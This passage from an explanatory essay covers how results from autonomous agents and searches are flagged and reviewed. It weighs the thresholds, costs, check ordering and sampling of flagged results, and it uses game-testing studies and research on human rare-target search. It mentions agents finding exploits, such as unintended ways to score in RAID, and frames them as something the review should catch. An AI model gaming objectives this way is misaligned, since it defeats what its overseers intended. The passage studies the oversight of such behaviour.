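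*Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (Maniar and Banatt, 2026) uses no novelty reward. Its agent plays an unpublished role-playing game and, when something looks wrong, reports what it expected and what it observed, which is a verbal form of a surprise score. Maniar and Banatt prepared 48 quests, each in one version with a planted bug and one without. A separate language model checked every report against the game's code and the list of planted bugs. The four models tested as the agent found between 44% and 65% of the planted bugs, plus 3 to 11 that nobody had planted. At most 10.7% of any model's reports were false.

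Maniar and Banatt warn that this last figure is not a false alarm rate in the usual sense. In the invented queue, the flag goes off for only 2% of ordinary results, yet 70% of the flagged results are ordinary.

These studies mostly measure what the agents find, though some measure only the exploration. For example, *Curiosity Driven Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for 3D Game Testing* (Ferdous, Kifetew and colleagues, 2025) measures how much of the game the agents covered and how long it took. The studies provide little evidence about how accurately people sort the finds.

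### Thresholds and costs

A lower threshold catches more exploits and discoveries but also lets in more ordinary results. Here is the invented queue at three settings, the middle one being the original:

| Setting | Exploits and discoveries flagged | Ordinary results flagged | Exploits in queue | Discoveries in queue | Queue length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50% | 0.5% | 50 | 2.5 | 102 |
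| Middle | 80% | 2% | 80 | 4 | 282 |
| Loose | 95% | 20% | 95 | 4.75 | 2,079 |

Moving from the middle setting to the loose one adds about 1,800 results to the queue. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take 300 hours and turn up 15 more exploits and, on average, 0.75 more discoveries. The TITAN paper suggests adjusting the threshold for bug reports to the staff available. This is sensible because reviewers may catch less from a long queue they don't finish than from a short one.

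The right setting also depends on what a mistake costs. An exploit in a hockey game annoys players until the studio fixes it, while one in a fusion reactor's controller could damage the machine. If we ignore ordinary results, adopting a result without further study pays off on average only if

P(discovery) × benefit > P(exploit) × harm

With the flag alone, a discovery would have to be worth more than 20 times the harm from an exploit. The check would lower this threshold to 2.2 times, and a second check that was equally good and made its errors independently would lower it to about 0.25 times.

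When a reviewer discards a discovery, its benefit is lost and usually nobody finds out, whereas people tend to notice a deployed exploit sooner or later. Reviewers therefore get more feedback about the exploits they accept than about the discoveries they reject, which could make them too quick to reject. Rereading the flagged results that the check rejected would recover the missing 0.4 of a discovery, but it would take 92 more inspections. That might be worth the time in a search for new drugs, but not in one for faster sorting code.

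### Check first or flag first?

With fixed thresholds, the same 190 results remain whether flagging or checking comes first. Checking first takes 10,000 checks instead of 282. This is worthwhile for hidden test cases, which a computer can run with little compute, because the check would also reject 18 of the 20 exploits that the flag missed. It is not feasible for trials on a real robot, so the surprise score is needed to choose which results get a trial.

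The order matters more when the reviewer can't finish the queue. A reviewer who has time for only 50 flagged results, chosen at random, would see an average of 0.7 discoveries if the check came later and 0.95 if it came first. The gain is modest because most of the queued results are ordinary either way.

### Sampling what the flag left out

A reviewer who reads only the flagged results leaves 9,718 unread, including 20 exploits and one discovery. Reading a random 100 of these would give a 19% chance of finding at least one of the exploits. For a 95% chance, the reviewer would have to read about 1,350.

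Randomly sampling unflagged results works well for noticing that the flag has stopped working, but poorly for finding a few missed exploits. If an exploit became so common that the flag missed it, and it made up 10% of the unflagged results, a random sample of 30 would include at least one case 96% of the time. If a reviewer reads 300 and finds no exploits, the true share is probably below 1%, although that could still mean almost 100 exploits.

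Samples can also reveal things that a program was never set up to record. RAID described each strategy by where the agent shot from and how. Some agents found ways to score without shooting, and the program at first left those strategies off its list. The samples need to be full recordings, because a summary would leave out the same things the flag misses.

### How well do people judge flagged results?

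No published experiment appears to have measured how well people tell exploits from discoveries in a queue like this one. The closest evidence, from people searching for rare things, is discouraging. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts a laboratory study by Wolfe and colleagues in which searchers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

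Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 50 breast X-rays with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal work than in that session.

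Flagging therefore shortens the search for exploits and raises their share of the results under review from 1% to 28%, which should make each one harder to overlook. It also shortens the search for discoveries, but they make up only 1.4% of the queue. That share is higher than in cancer screening or baggage checks, where *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of targets well below 1%, but it is still close to the share in the laboratory condition that produced the 30% miss rate. At that miss rate, a reviewer would recognize 2.8 of the four discoveries on average.

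The comparison is loose, because a searcher looks at an image briefly and a reviewer may spend an hour on a log. But the reviewer may also be tempted to call every remaining item an exploit, because once the ordinary results are gone, that answer is right 95% of the time, even though it discards every discovery. Move 37 looked like an operator's mistake to experts, even though they were watching just one game.

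People also respond more slowly or less often when false alarms are frequent. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes this "cry wolf" effect and explains that designers of safety alarms usually set thresholds very low to avoid missing a critical event, so most alarms are false. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts from hospital patient monitors. Thirty reported mainly negative effects and 14 reported positive ones, and some staff had deliberately turned alarms off.

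The effect is not universal. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* found that drivers ignored warnings whether or not the system was fairly reliable, and it cites simulator studies in which people complied about equally at different false alarm rates. Still, reducing the number of alarms seems to help. In *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, 15 care providers worked with default thresholds and 15 with thresholds adjusted to the patient's condition. The second group had fewer alarms and responded to a larger share of them. This is another reason, besides the hours of reading saved, to prefer the strict or middle setting to the loose one.

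Making people better at spotting rare items is hard. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. The only one that worked was mixing in bursts of trials with many targets and telling people how they had done, but it also led to more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding test cases to the workload did not catch more cancers than having two people read each scan.

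In a review queue, planted cases may be better used to measure how often the reviewer rejects real discoveries. If a team mixes in 20 old discoveries, disguised as new results, and the reviewer rejects eight of them, the team is probably throwing away new discoveries too.
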